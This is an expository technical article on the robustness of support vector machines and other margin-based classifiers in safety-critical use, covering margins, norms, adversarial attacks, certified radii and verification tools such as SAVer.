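# Margin-based and one-class classifiers in safety-critical use: robustness to perturbation and its limits

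## Background: classifiers, margins and small changes to the input

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a scanned digit to one of ten numerals, or a set of engine readings to "normal" or "faulty". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to another, and the margin of an input is its distance from that boundary. An input with a large margin must change a lot before the classifier assigns it to a different class. Support vector machines, a family of classifiers whose present form dates from the 1990s, place the boundary to make the margin around the training examples as large as possible. This appeals to people who run aircraft, hospitals or vehicles, because the inputs they meet in service never quite match those in the training set. How well a large margin protects them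 depends a good deal on the kind of change and on how one measures its size.

### Linear classifiers and support vector machines

The simplest classifier has two classes and a linear score. An input is a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. The classifier has one weight for each number and a constant $b$, and computes

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b.$$

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The boundary is the set of inputs with score zero, which is a line when the input has two numbers, a plane when it has three, and a "hyperplane" in general. For example, with two sensor readings, weights $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -10$, the input $(2, 3)$ scores $6 + 12 - 10 = 8$ and the input $(1, 1)$ scores $-3$, so they fall on opposite sides of the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 10$.

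If one hyperplane separates the two classes in a training set, so as a rule do infinitely many others. A support vector machine picks the one with the widest empty strip around it. Write $y_i = 1$ or $y_i = -1$ for the class of training example $x_i$, and fix the scale of the weights by requiring every example to score at least 1 in size, on the correct side. The strip is then $2/\|w\|$ wide, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector, so the widest strip goes with the smallest weights:

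$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

This is the hard-margin support vector machine. The training examples that meet their constraint with equality lie on the edges of the strip and are called support vectors. The solution $w$ is a weighted sum of the support vectors alone, so deleting every other training example and retraining would give the same boundary.

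Real data seldom separate so cleanly. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, introduced the soft margin to deal with this. Each example receives a slack $\xi_i$, the amount by which it falls short of its constraint, and the optimisation charges for the slack:

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to } y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0.$$

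An example with slack between 0 and 1 lies inside the strip but on the correct side; above 1, the classifier gets it wrong. Increasing the constant $C$ reduces violations but narrows the strip. Cortes and Vapnik penalise the size of the shortfalls rather than the number of errors because minimising the number of errors is NP-complete in general (nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it). Their experiments used the square of the total slack; the plain sum above, which they treat in an appendix, is now the usual version. Under a soft margin, some training examples may lie almost on the boundary or beyond it, so the width of the strip is no longer a distance that every training example keeps from the boundary.

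The 1995 argument for a wide margin concerned generalisation, meaning accuracy on new examples from the same source. If a hyperplane separates the training data, the expected error rate on a new example is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples, regardless of how many dimensions the space has. This argument does not cover inputs altered by tampering or worn sensors, so the claim that a wide margin also protects against such changes needs a separate argument.

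### Kernels

Many problems call for a curved boundary. The kernel method gets one by mapping the inputs into a feature space with more coordinates (the squares and products of the original numbers, say) and drawing a flat boundary there, which is curved when one looks at it in the original space. The number of coordinates can become absurd. For images of 256 pixels and polynomials of degree seven, Cortes and Vapnik put it at about $10^{16}$. But training and classification need only the dot products between pairs of mapped inputs, and a kernel function $K(x, z)$ computes such a dot product directly from the two original inputs. The score becomes

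$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b,$$

a sum over the support vectors, with $\alpha_i$ the weight that training gives each of them. On handwritten digits from the US Postal Service this took the error rate from 12.0% with a flat boundary to 4.7% at degree two and 4.3% at degree seven, where each of the ten classifiers used on average 190 support vectors out of 7,300 training images.

The most common kernel in the safety literature is the Gaussian, $K(x, z) = \exp(-\|x - z\|^2/s^2)$. It measures similarity and equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.37 for inputs a distance $s$ apart, 0.02 at $2s$ and almost 0 at $3s$. When the kernel width $s$ is small, each support vector affects only its immediate surroundings, so the boundary can follow the data closely. A large $s$ makes the boundary smoother. Far from every support vector, all the kernel values approach 0 and the score approaches $b$,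 so the classifier gives the same answer in every direction even though no training examples are nearby.

### Input margin and output margin

The earlier classifier, with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -10$, gives the input $(2, 3)$ a score of 8. The nearest point on the boundary is $(1.04, 1.72)$, at a distance of 1.6. If we double the weights and bias to $w = (6, 8)$ and $b = -20$, the boundary, $6x_1 + 8x_2 = 20$, is still the same line. The output margin (how far the score is from the threshold, here zero) doubles to 16, but the input margin (the smallest change to the input that changes the decision) is still 1.6. A high score is therefore not evidence of robustness unless we know how fast the score can change as the input changes.

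A multi-class classifier computes one score per class, and its output margin is the gap between the two highest scores. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls this gap the logit margin and reserves "margin" for the distance in input space. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), the literature uses "margin" interchangeably for output margins, input margins and "hidden" margins, which are distances in an internal representation. Kernel machines maximise a hidden margin, a distance in feature space. Output margins are easy to compute for any classifier, but input margins are hard to compute for nonlinear ones, so it is tempting to report an output margin as if it were an input margin.

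### Measuring the size of a change

The "smallest change" depends on how we measure changes, and three norms are the most common. Suppose one reading rises by 0.5 and another falls by 1.2. The $\ell_1$ norm adds the absolute changes and gives 1.7. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length, $\sqrt{0.25 + 1.44} = 1.3$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change, 1.2.

The three norms differ widely when the input consists of many numbers. A standard test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, allows every number to change by up to 8/255 of its full range, which is an $\ell_\infty$ limit. If every number changes by that much, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is about 1.74. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested some networks under that limit and others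 under an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly just because both concern "small" changes. With physical sensors, a norm may combine temperature in degrees with pressure in bars, so somebody has to choose their relative scale, and that choice affects which point of the boundary is nearest.

### Noise, drift and adversaries

In high dimensions, random noise is much less likely to alter a classifier's decision than a chosen change of the same length. Only the part of a change that points along $w$ alters a linear score, and a random direction in $d$ dimensions typically has only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along $w$. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, with high probability, noise in a random direction must be of the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest change that alters the decision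 to have the same effect. For a CIFAR-10 image that factor is about 55. The result also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. The factor shrinks quickly when the noise is only partly random, falling to 10 if someone can pick the worst direction within a random subspace that has 1% of the dimensions. A classifier that passes a noise test may therefore still have boundaries very close to its inputs.

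Drift is a lasting shift in the readings, or in what they mean. A public dataset at the UCI Machine Learning Repository holds 13,910 measurements of six gases from 16 chemical sensors over 36 months. The measurements all came from the same sensor array under tightly controlled conditions, yet *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, by the team that produced the dataset, still calls drift the most challenging problem in chemical sensing. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (2021) uses these data as a stand-in for factory conditions, with the first ten months as the undrifted reference and months 11 to 36 as the test. Drift can push successive readings in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it, and nobody sets its size in advance. A margin absorbs drift until the accumulated shift exceeds the margin, and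 after that the errors are systematic.

An adversary chooses the change deliberately. The usual model gives the adversary an attack budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed in a stated norm, and an adversarial perturbation is a change within that budget that produces a wrong decision. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, observe that such perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. They add that the mathematics does not require malicious intent. The reason to study the adversary in safety work is that if no change of length $\epsilon$ or less can alter a decision, no noise or drift within that length can either. Robustness to noise does not imply the same robustness to an adversary, and the gap is the factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

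### Attacks and certificates

One way to find out whether a harmful change exists within the budget is to search for it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most widely used attack, starts at the input or at a random point close by and computes the direction in which a small change most increases the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. It takes a step in that direction, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step exceeds the budget, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, and the researchers conjectured that no other attack that relies on gradients would do much better. They did not rule out isolated points with higher loss, and they conceded that one can never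 be certain an attack has found the worst example.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD with an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error and another that searches at random without using gradients. A network is counted as correct on an input only if all four attacks fail. They tested 49 published networks trained to resist attack, and all but one had lower accuracy than originally reported. In 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points, and one network's accuracy fell from 64% to zero. The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only slightly, from a reported 47% to 44%.

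One cause of the inflated figures was the scale of the scores. In one network the output margin was so large that the gradient of the loss rounded to zero in almost every coordinate. PGD then had no direction to follow, so the network looked more robust than it was. When Croce and Hein divided all the scores by a constant, which changes no decision, PGD found harmful changes that it had missed. With the original scores, the network's accuracy was 80% under a gradient attack on that loss and 40% under the full AutoAttack.

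Instead of searching for a perturbation that changes the decision at a given input, one can try to obtain a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius does so. A successful attack shows that the decision can be changed, but a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that would change it. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also notes. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound. The two bounds are occasionally close. For one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proven lower bound of 93.32% and found 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies in between. The gap is often much wider, since certificates are "rigorous but often conservative" (*From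 Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Brau and colleagues argue that robustness and certifiability are independent properties. A network may be robust even when there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier can always be certified, but if its margins are tiny, the certificates cover only tiny perturbations. A certificate also shows only that a decision is stable. If the classifier is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood of that input.

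### The appeal to safety engineers

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as reducing both risk and uncertainty about harmful events, and points out that harm often arises in rare or unexpected conditions. Average accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to how a classifier behaves in those conditions. Other branches of engineering prepare for them by building in extra capacity. If a cable breaks at 30 kilonewtons and its design load is 10, it has a safety factor of 3 and a safety margin of 20 kilonewtons. An input margin also looks like a measured distance between normal operation and failure.

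The likeness is imperfect because engineers establish a breaking load by breaking cables, whereas a decision boundary marks where the classifier's answer changes, which may not be where the correct answer changes. Varshney warns that distance from the boundary is "fairly meaningless" in regions with few or no training examples, because the boundary there reflects the method's built-in assumptions rather than data. The safety margin Varshney proposes for machine learning measures loss rather than distance to a boundary. It is how far a model's expected loss exceeds the best achievable, under the least favourable assumption about the data. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the term to the gap between performance in training and performance on the open road, which is also not a distance to a boundary.

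Safety-critical users also lack examples of failure. A two-class support vector machine needs many examples of both classes, and operators will not destroy engines to collect data on failures. One-class classifiers learn from normal operation alone and raise an alarm at any input that falls outside it. They are usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random anomaly gets a more abnormal score than a random normal input. Suppose two anomalies have abnormality scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal inputs have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The anomaly has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower value means that the detector tends to score anomalies as more normal than normal inputs.

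The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be computed without choosing a threshold, but a monitor in service needs one. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an anomaly, and that a detector with an excellent AUROC catches 95% of anomalies and flags 1% of normal inputs at the chosen threshold. It will raise about a hundred false alarms for every anomaly it catches.

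## What a margin guarantees at a single input

For a linear classifier, the input margin has an exact formula in any norm. Most classifiers in use are nonlinear, and for them one can usually compute only a lower bound on the margin, which is a distance within which the decision provably cannot change.

### The distance to a flat boundary

Take an input $x$ with a positive score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. A change $\delta$ turns the score into $f(x) + w \cdot \delta$, so it reaches the boundary only if it lowers the score by the full amount $f(x)$. How far a change of a given size can lower the score depends on the dual norm of the weights, $\|w\|_*$, which is the largest value of $w \cdot u$ over all changes $u$ of size 1. It follows that

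$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_* \, \|\delta\|,$$

which is Hölder's inequality. Some direction always gives equality, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary has size

$$\text{distance}(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

The dual of the $\ell_2$ norm is the $\ell_2$ norm itself. If the limit is on the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every coordinate may move by the full amount, and the most damaging change moves each one against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by the limit times the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual norm is $\ell_1$. If the limit is on the $\ell_1$ norm, the absolute changes to the coordinates may add up to at most the limit. The most damaging change applies the full amount to the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is $\ell_\infty$.

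For example, let $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and $x = (3, 4)$. The score is $9 + 16 - 5 = 20$.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of $w$ | Distance | Change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 5 | 4 | $(-2.4, -3.2)$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 7 | 2.86 | $(-2.86, -2.86)$ |
| $\ell_1$ | 4 | 5 | $(0, -5)$ |

The input and the boundary are the same in all three rows. With several classes, the same formula applies to the gap between the highest score and each other score, with the difference of the two classes' weight vectors in place of $w$. The margin is the smallest of these distances.

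The formula also implies that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ in the worst case. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) uses the $\ell_2$ version in training, where an example may lie anywhere in a ball of radius $\rho$ and its score can fall by up to $\rho\|w\|_2$.

### Chosen changes and random ones

Suppose a linear classifier takes 10,000 numbers as input, and an input lies at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1 from the boundary. The only change of length 1 that reaches the boundary is the one that points straight at it. A change of length 1 in a random direction typically moves the input only about 0.01 towards or away from the boundary, because $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The chance that it moves the input at least 0.05 towards the boundary is about 3 in 10 million. A random change would have to be about 100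 long to have a one-in-six chance of crossing the boundary.

This is the simplest case of the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ that Fawzi and colleagues proved. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the factor depends on the weights. If noise moves every number in the input up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the score typically changes by about $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, whereas an adversary can change it by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. With 10,000 equal weights, the adversary's change is 100 times as large. With four equal weights and the rest zero, it is twice as large. So a classifier that relies on a handful of sensors is nearly as exposed to random errors as to deliberate ones.

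The factor also depends on the boundary being fairly flat. If a classifier accepts everything inside a sphere of radius 1, an input 0.9 from the centre has a margin of 0.1. In high dimensions, a random change is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre to the input. A random change of length $r$ therefore leaves the input about $\sqrt{0.81 + r^2}$ from the centre, which is outside the sphere once $r$ exceeds 0.44. That is 4.4 times the margin, and adding more dimensions does not increase it. For an input at the centre, the factor is 1, because a change in any direction reaches the boundary once its length equals the margin.

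Curvature can also shift the average score. Noise that averages to zero doesn't change the average of a linear score, but it can change the average of a nonlinear one. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) studied typing errors and format changes in the prompts of three language models. The average output under such changes was often some distance from the output for the clean prompt, so the clean output's distance to the boundary could be a misleading measure of robustness. The shift reduced robustness on some tasks and increased it on others. A worst-case guarantee covers such a shift, because an average is never worse than the worst case, but an estimate that relies on the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ may miss it.

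### Curved boundaries and Lipschitz constants

For a nonlinear score, a bound on how fast the score can change is enough for a certificate. A score has Lipschitz constant $L$, in a stated norm, if

$$|f(x) - f(z)| \le L\,\|x - z\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } z.$$

If the score $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, any change to the input $x$ smaller than $|f(x)|/L$ moves the score by less than $|f(x)|$, so the score keeps its sign. This makes $|f(x)|/L$ a certified radius. For a linear score with weights $w$, $L = \|w\|_*$ and the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. Rescaling the score changes the output margin $|f(x)|$ and $L$ by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same. Some neural networks are designed with a small $L$ to make this certificate useful.

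For a curved boundary, $|f(x)|/L$ is only a lower bound on the true distance, and it can be far too small because the steepest part of the score determines $L$, even if that part is far from the input. Take a score of one variable that equals $x$ up to $x = 10$ and then climbs by 100 per unit. At $x = 5$ the boundary is 5 away, but $L = 100$ and the certified radius is 0.05. Bounding the slope only within some radius $R$ of the input can give a larger certified radius. If the local constant is $L_R$, the certified radius is the smaller of $R$ and $|f(x)|/L_R$. In the example, $R = 5$ gives a local constant of 1 and a certified radius of 5, which equals the true distance.

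The slope at the input alone does not give a certificate, because the score may become steeper between the input and the boundary. Penalising that slope is still a reasonable training method. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues train kernel classifiers against attack by penalising the dual norm of the gradient at each training example, since a perturbation within a small budget $\epsilon$ changes the score by at most about $\epsilon$ times that norm.

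### The Gaussian kernel

A kernel machine draws a flat boundary in feature space, so the distance formula is exact there. Write $\phi(x)$ for the image of $x$ in feature space. Its distance from the boundary is $m = |f(x)|/\|w\|$, and this is easy to compute because the kernel gives $\|w\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\alpha_j y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$. But an attacker or a worn sensor changes $x$, and can move $\phi(x)$ only by way of $x$. To turn $m$ into a statement about inputs, we need to know how far a change in $x$ moves $\phi(x)$. For the Gaussian kernel of width $s$,

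$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(z)\|^2 = K(x,x) + K(z,z) - 2K(x,z) = 2 - 2e^{-\|x - z\|^2/s^2}.$$

The decision cannot change until $\phi(x)$ has moved by at least $m$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $m^2$ and solving for the input distance gives the certified $\ell_2$ radius

$$r = s\sqrt{-\ln\left(1 - \tfrac{m^2}{2}\right)}.$$

With $m = 0.5$, the radius is $0.365s$. No change shorter than 0.73 can alter the decision if $s$ is 2, and none shorter than 0.073 can if $s$ is 0.2. The formula requires $m$ to be below $\sqrt{2}$. The images of two inputs are always less than $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so if any input had a larger $m$, the classifier would give the same answer for every input. For small $m$, the radius is close to $ms/\sqrt{2}$, which is the Lipschitz certificate with $L = \sqrt{2}\,\|w\|/s$.

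Narrowing the kernel therefore shrinks the guarantee in proportion if $m$ stays the same, but $m$ may also fall. With a very narrow kernel, the images of the training examples are almost perpendicular to one another, so when a hard-margin machine is trained on $n$ examples, half from each class, each image is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the boundary. With 10,000 examples, $m$ is 0.01 and the certified radius is $0.007s$.

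A smaller certified radius does not show that the boundary is closer. The formula assumes that a change in $x$ might move $\phi(x)$ straight towards the boundary, but the images of real inputs lie on a curved surface, and there may be no input in that direction. The simplest case has two training examples, one from each class, a distance $D$ apart. By symmetry, the boundary runs midway between them, so the true distance from each is $0.5D$ for every kernel width $s$. The certified radius, however, falls by a factor of about nine, from $0.499D$ when $s = 10D$ to $0.415D$ when $s = D$ and $0.054D$ when $s = D/10$.

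This helps to explain a seemingly contradictory result from Yadav and colleagues, who attacked kernel machines on image data and found that a shorter length scale (their name for the kernel width) made the machines more robust. An attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary and a certificate gives a lower bound, so the two bounds can move in opposite directions. A narrow kernel might also have left the attacks without a usable gradient, but they checked with an attack that needs no gradient and found no sign of this in the standard kernel machines.

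### Verifying a support vector machine

The Gaussian radius depends on the support vectors only through the number $m$, but a verifier can prove more by working through the whole sum. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) introduced the first tool to do this, SAVer. It uses abstract interpretation, a program-analysis technique that runs a calculation on a description of a whole set of inputs at once.

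Suppose every pixel of an image may change by up to $\delta$. SAVer takes the range of values each pixel can have, applies the score's arithmetic to these ranges, and obtains a range that contains every score the permitted changes can produce. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the decision cannot change. If the range includes zero, SAVer returns "don't know". The method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a decision that a permitted change could alter, but incomplete, meaning that it may fail to certify a robust decision.

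For a linear classifier with two classes, the computed range of scores is exact. It runs from $f(x) - \delta\|w\|_1$ to $f(x) + \delta\|w\|_1$, matching the dual-norm formula, and is a little narrower if some pixels are already near black or white. If the range of scores includes zero, an attack succeeds by moving each pixel to one end of its allowed range, chosen by the sign of its weight, so that the score moves toward the other class.

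Nonlinear kernels are harder because each pixel appears in the sum once for every support vector, and range arithmetic treats these occurrences as unrelated. If $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, range arithmetic puts $x - x$ between $-2$ and $2$, although it is always 0. Ranzato and Zanella lessen this loss of precision with reduced affine forms, in which $x - x$ comes to 0. These forms express each quantity as a constant, plus a multiple of each pixel's own change, plus one error term that accumulates the approximations made at nonlinear steps.

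Their illustration is a classifier with two inputs, four support vectors and a polynomial kernel of degree two. At the point $(5, 1)$, with each coordinate free to move by 1, plain ranges put the score between $-9.2$ and $12.7$, which proves nothing. The affine form is

$$1.635 - 0.681\,\epsilon_1 + 0.001\,\epsilon_2 + 0.753\,\epsilon_r,$$

where each $\epsilon$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. The score is therefore between 0.20 and 3.07, and the decision is safe. Affine forms are not tighter in every case, so SAVer computes both ranges and takes their overlap. It also rounds the ends of each range outwards, because a proof about exact real numbers may fail for a program that rounds.

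SAVer's analysis loses more precision when there are more than two classes. To recognise ten digits, the classifier compares each of the 45 pairs of digits and chooses the digit with the most wins. SAVer computes which results are possible in each comparison, but not which results can occur together. A rival class may therefore appear able to win four comparisons when no single input lets it win more than two. This can prevent SAVer from proving robustness even if its analysis of each comparison is exact.

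Zanella (2019), in a shorter paper also called *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, reports the share of MNIST test images for which SAVer could prove a Gaussian-kernel machine's classification robust. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the share was 99.8% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01, 93.6% at 0.05, 48.0% at 0.08 and 16.4% at 0.10. The tests left out the roughly 3% of images that the machine misclassified. Verification took about 0.42 seconds per image at every radius. The steep fall after 0.05 may mean that many boundaries lie at about that distance or that the approximations become too loose there, but these figures don't show which.

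Ranzato and Zanella tested linear, Gaussian and polynomial kernels (of degree two, three and nine) on MNIST, and the Gaussian gave the highest provable robustness. They also compared two of their support vector machines with published results for neural networks from the DeepPoly verifier. The comparison covers the first 100 test images, and they read the network figures off charts.

| $\ell_\infty$ radius | SVM, Gaussian kernel | SVM, polynomial of degree 9 | Network trained against PGD attacks | Network with standard training |
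|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.020 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.030 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

The table compares what two different tools could prove about two different kinds of classifier. The 10% in the bottom corner might mean that the network has small margins or that DeepPoly could not establish its margins. Finding out would require attacks on the same networks.

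Robustness was harder to prove on Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothing in the same format. The gap between the two datasets was also wide when the permitted change replaced the border of the image with arbitrary pixels. The border of a digit image is mostly empty, whereas a coat or a boot often reaches the edge. Training on more examples reduced provable robustness on MNIST. Ranzato and Zanella attribute this to overfitting, though a larger training set also means more support vectors, and so more terms in which approximation errors can build up. SAVer could certify far fewer of the images that the machines got wrong, so wrong answers tended to be less stable than right ones.

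Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, showed that some of SAVer's failures came from the tool itself. They look for the lowest score, counted in favour of the current decision, that any permitted change can produce. The decision is robust if that score is above zero. For nonlinear kernels this problem is generally too hard to solve exactly, so they write the machine as a small neural network and relax the equations that connect its layers. For the Gaussian kernel, one layer squares differences and another takes exponentials. The relaxed problem allows the equations to be violated, but each violation changes the objective at a rate called a multiplier. With any choice of multipliers, the minimum of the relaxed problem is no higher than the true worst-case score, so a positive minimum proves that the decision is robust.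 The method adjusts the multipliers step by step to raise this lower bound.

Liu and colleagues tested their verifier, SDVer, on two-class support vector machines with 100 test images per dataset. It proved as many decisions robust as SAVer did on linear kernels, where SAVer is already exact, and as many or slightly more on polynomial kernels. It proved clearly more on Gaussian kernels, so SAVer had missed some robust decisions there. SDVer was slower than SAVer and handles only two classes. Fewer decisions could be proved robust for telling 4 from 9 than for telling 0 from 1, as one would expect, since 4 and 9 look more alike.

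More recent work has moved towards general tools. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) translates support vector machines with linear, polynomial or Gaussian kernels into a form that neural network verifiers accept. In a test of a linear machine on ten MNIST images, one such verifier gave the same results as SAVer, with eight decisions robust and two not. It took about 20 seconds per image, compared with about 45 milliseconds for SAVer. This test is little evidence about the Gaussian case, but the platform can check properties that SAVer cannot express, and SAVer no longer seems to be under development. The study also gives a reason not to rely on a single verifier. On a benchmark from aircraft collision avoidance, the Python version of the Marabou verifier reported a counterexample to a property that the original version had proved, possibly because of rounding.

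Yadav and colleagues describe kernel machines as difficult to certify because their boundaries are not convex. They estimate the distance from each input to the boundary by attacking the input repeatedly, lowering the perturbation budget when an attack succeeds and raising it when one fails, to find the smallest budget that works. This gives only an upper bound on the distance.

### From a margin to a claim about safety

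People who cite a large margin as a safety feature usually want to conclude that no change to the input within stated limits can make the system give a wrong answer. Even if the classifier is right about the unaltered input, that conclusion still needs five premises.

1. The distance applies to the quantities that the attacker, or the fault, can change. A distance in feature space has to be converted into a distance in input space, as for the Gaussian kernel. Units matter as well. Alberti and colleagues point out that verifiers often work on normalised inputs while engineers state limits in physical units. If the software divides a temperature by 50 before classifying it, a certified radius of 0.1 means 5 degrees.

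2. The distance is in the norm that describes the attacker's limits. The input in the first example has a margin of 4 in $\ell_2$ but only 2.86 in $\ell_\infty$, and the gap can be far wider when there are many inputs.

3. Margins on the training examples carry over to new inputs. This premise is needed for any promise made before the system enters service. An operator can do without it by computing a certificate for each input as it arrives. If the certified radius around the arriving input is larger than the budget, the unaltered input must lie within that radius and would have received the same decision. The operator then has to decide what to do with inputs whose radius is too small.

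4. The margin is larger than the budget. For the Gaussian-kernel machine on MNIST, this is proven for 94% of correctly classified images if the budget is 0.05, and for 16% if it is 0.10. Training does not settle what the budget should be. That has to come from the tolerances of the sensors or from a judgement about what an attacker can do.

5. The correct answer stays the same throughout the radius. Suppose a bearing is running normally, and counts as faulty once it is 3 degrees hotter. If the certified radius around the present reading is 4 degrees, the certificate proves that the classifier will still call the bearing normal during the first degree of the fault. A larger margin would make this error worse.

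## The argument that maximising the margin is robust optimisation

Robust optimisation means choosing the option whose worst result, over a stated set of disturbances, is the least bad. Maximising the margin is an example, and the proof is short. How much this helps safety depends on which disturbances the set contains, and they are not the ones a classifier encounters in use.

### Separable data

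Suppose a hyperplane separates the two classes in the training set, and we require a classifier to give every point within $\ell_2$ distance $r$ of a training example the same class as that example. A linear classifier that separates the classes meets this requirement if $r$ is less than the distance from its hyperplane to the nearest training example. The hard-margin support vector machine makes that distance as large as possible, so it tolerates a larger $r$ than any other linear classifier. Its limit on $r$ is $1/\|w\|$, half the width of the strip between the two classes.

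The result depends on the norm. Suppose one class has training examples $(0.5, 0.25)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the other has their mirror images $(-0.5, -0.25)$ and $(-0.5, -0.5)$. The support vector machine has weights proportional to $(2, 1)$, and the examples nearest its boundary are 0.56 away in the $\ell_2$ norm and 0.42 away in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A classifier with weights $(1, 0)$, which ignores the second reading, has a margin of 0.5 in both norms. It is therefore less robust than the support vector machine to $\ell_2$ perturbations but more robust to $\ell_\infty$ ones.

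The balls may also differ in size. Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, allow each training example its own $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon_i$ and define the "robust max-margin" classifier by

$$\text{minimise } \|w\| \quad \text{subject to } y_i(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 + \epsilon_i\|w\| \text{ for every } i.$$

An example with a larger budget has to lie further from the boundary. If a reading of 0 from one class is accurate to within 1, and a reading of 10 from the other class is accurate to within 5, the ordinary boundary is at 5 and the robust one (with a constant term added to the score) is at 3. In simulations with 100 training examples, 40% of them perturbed, the robust classifier made fewer errors than the ordinary one when the perturbations were large, and about as many when they were small.

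If every perturbation budget equals $\epsilon$, a robust solution exists only when $\epsilon$ is below the maximum margin. Salehi and Hassibi prove that the solution's weights are then a multiple of the hard-margin support vector machine's, so both have the same boundary. The hard-margin machine is therefore the robust solution for every such $\ell_2$ budget below the maximum margin.

### A theorem for overlapping classes

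When the classes overlap, every linear classifier makes errors on the training set, so training has to minimise a total loss. The soft margin uses the sum of the examples' slacks as this loss. In terms of the score $f(x)$, each slack is $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, which is called the hinge loss.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, imagine an adversary who can move the $n$ training examples, provided that the sizes of all the moves add up to at most $c$. They prove that if no hyperplane separates the training set, then for every linear classifier

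$$\max_{\|\delta_1\| + \dots + \|\delta_n\| \le c} \; \sum_{i=1}^n \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i - \delta_i)\bigr) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^n \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr) + c\,\|w\|_*.$$

The left-hand side is the worst total loss the adversary can cause. The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. Since the two sides are equal for every classifier, the same classifier minimises both.

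Suppose, for example, that a classifier has weights of length 5 and there are four training examples, with $y f(x)$ equal to $-0.5$, $0.4$, $1.2$ and $3$. The hinge losses are 1.5, 0.6, 0 and 0, which add up to 2.1. If $c = 0.1$, the adversary can lower the scores by $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ in total.

The adversary can always add at least $c\|w\|_*$ to the loss. Because no hyperplane separates the training set, the classifier gets at least one example wrong or leaves it exactly on the boundary. Its loss is already at least 1, so any further fall in its score raises the loss by the same amount. Using the whole budget on that example can lower its score by $c\|w\|_*$. In the worked example, the first loss rises from 1.5 to 2.0 and the total to 2.6.

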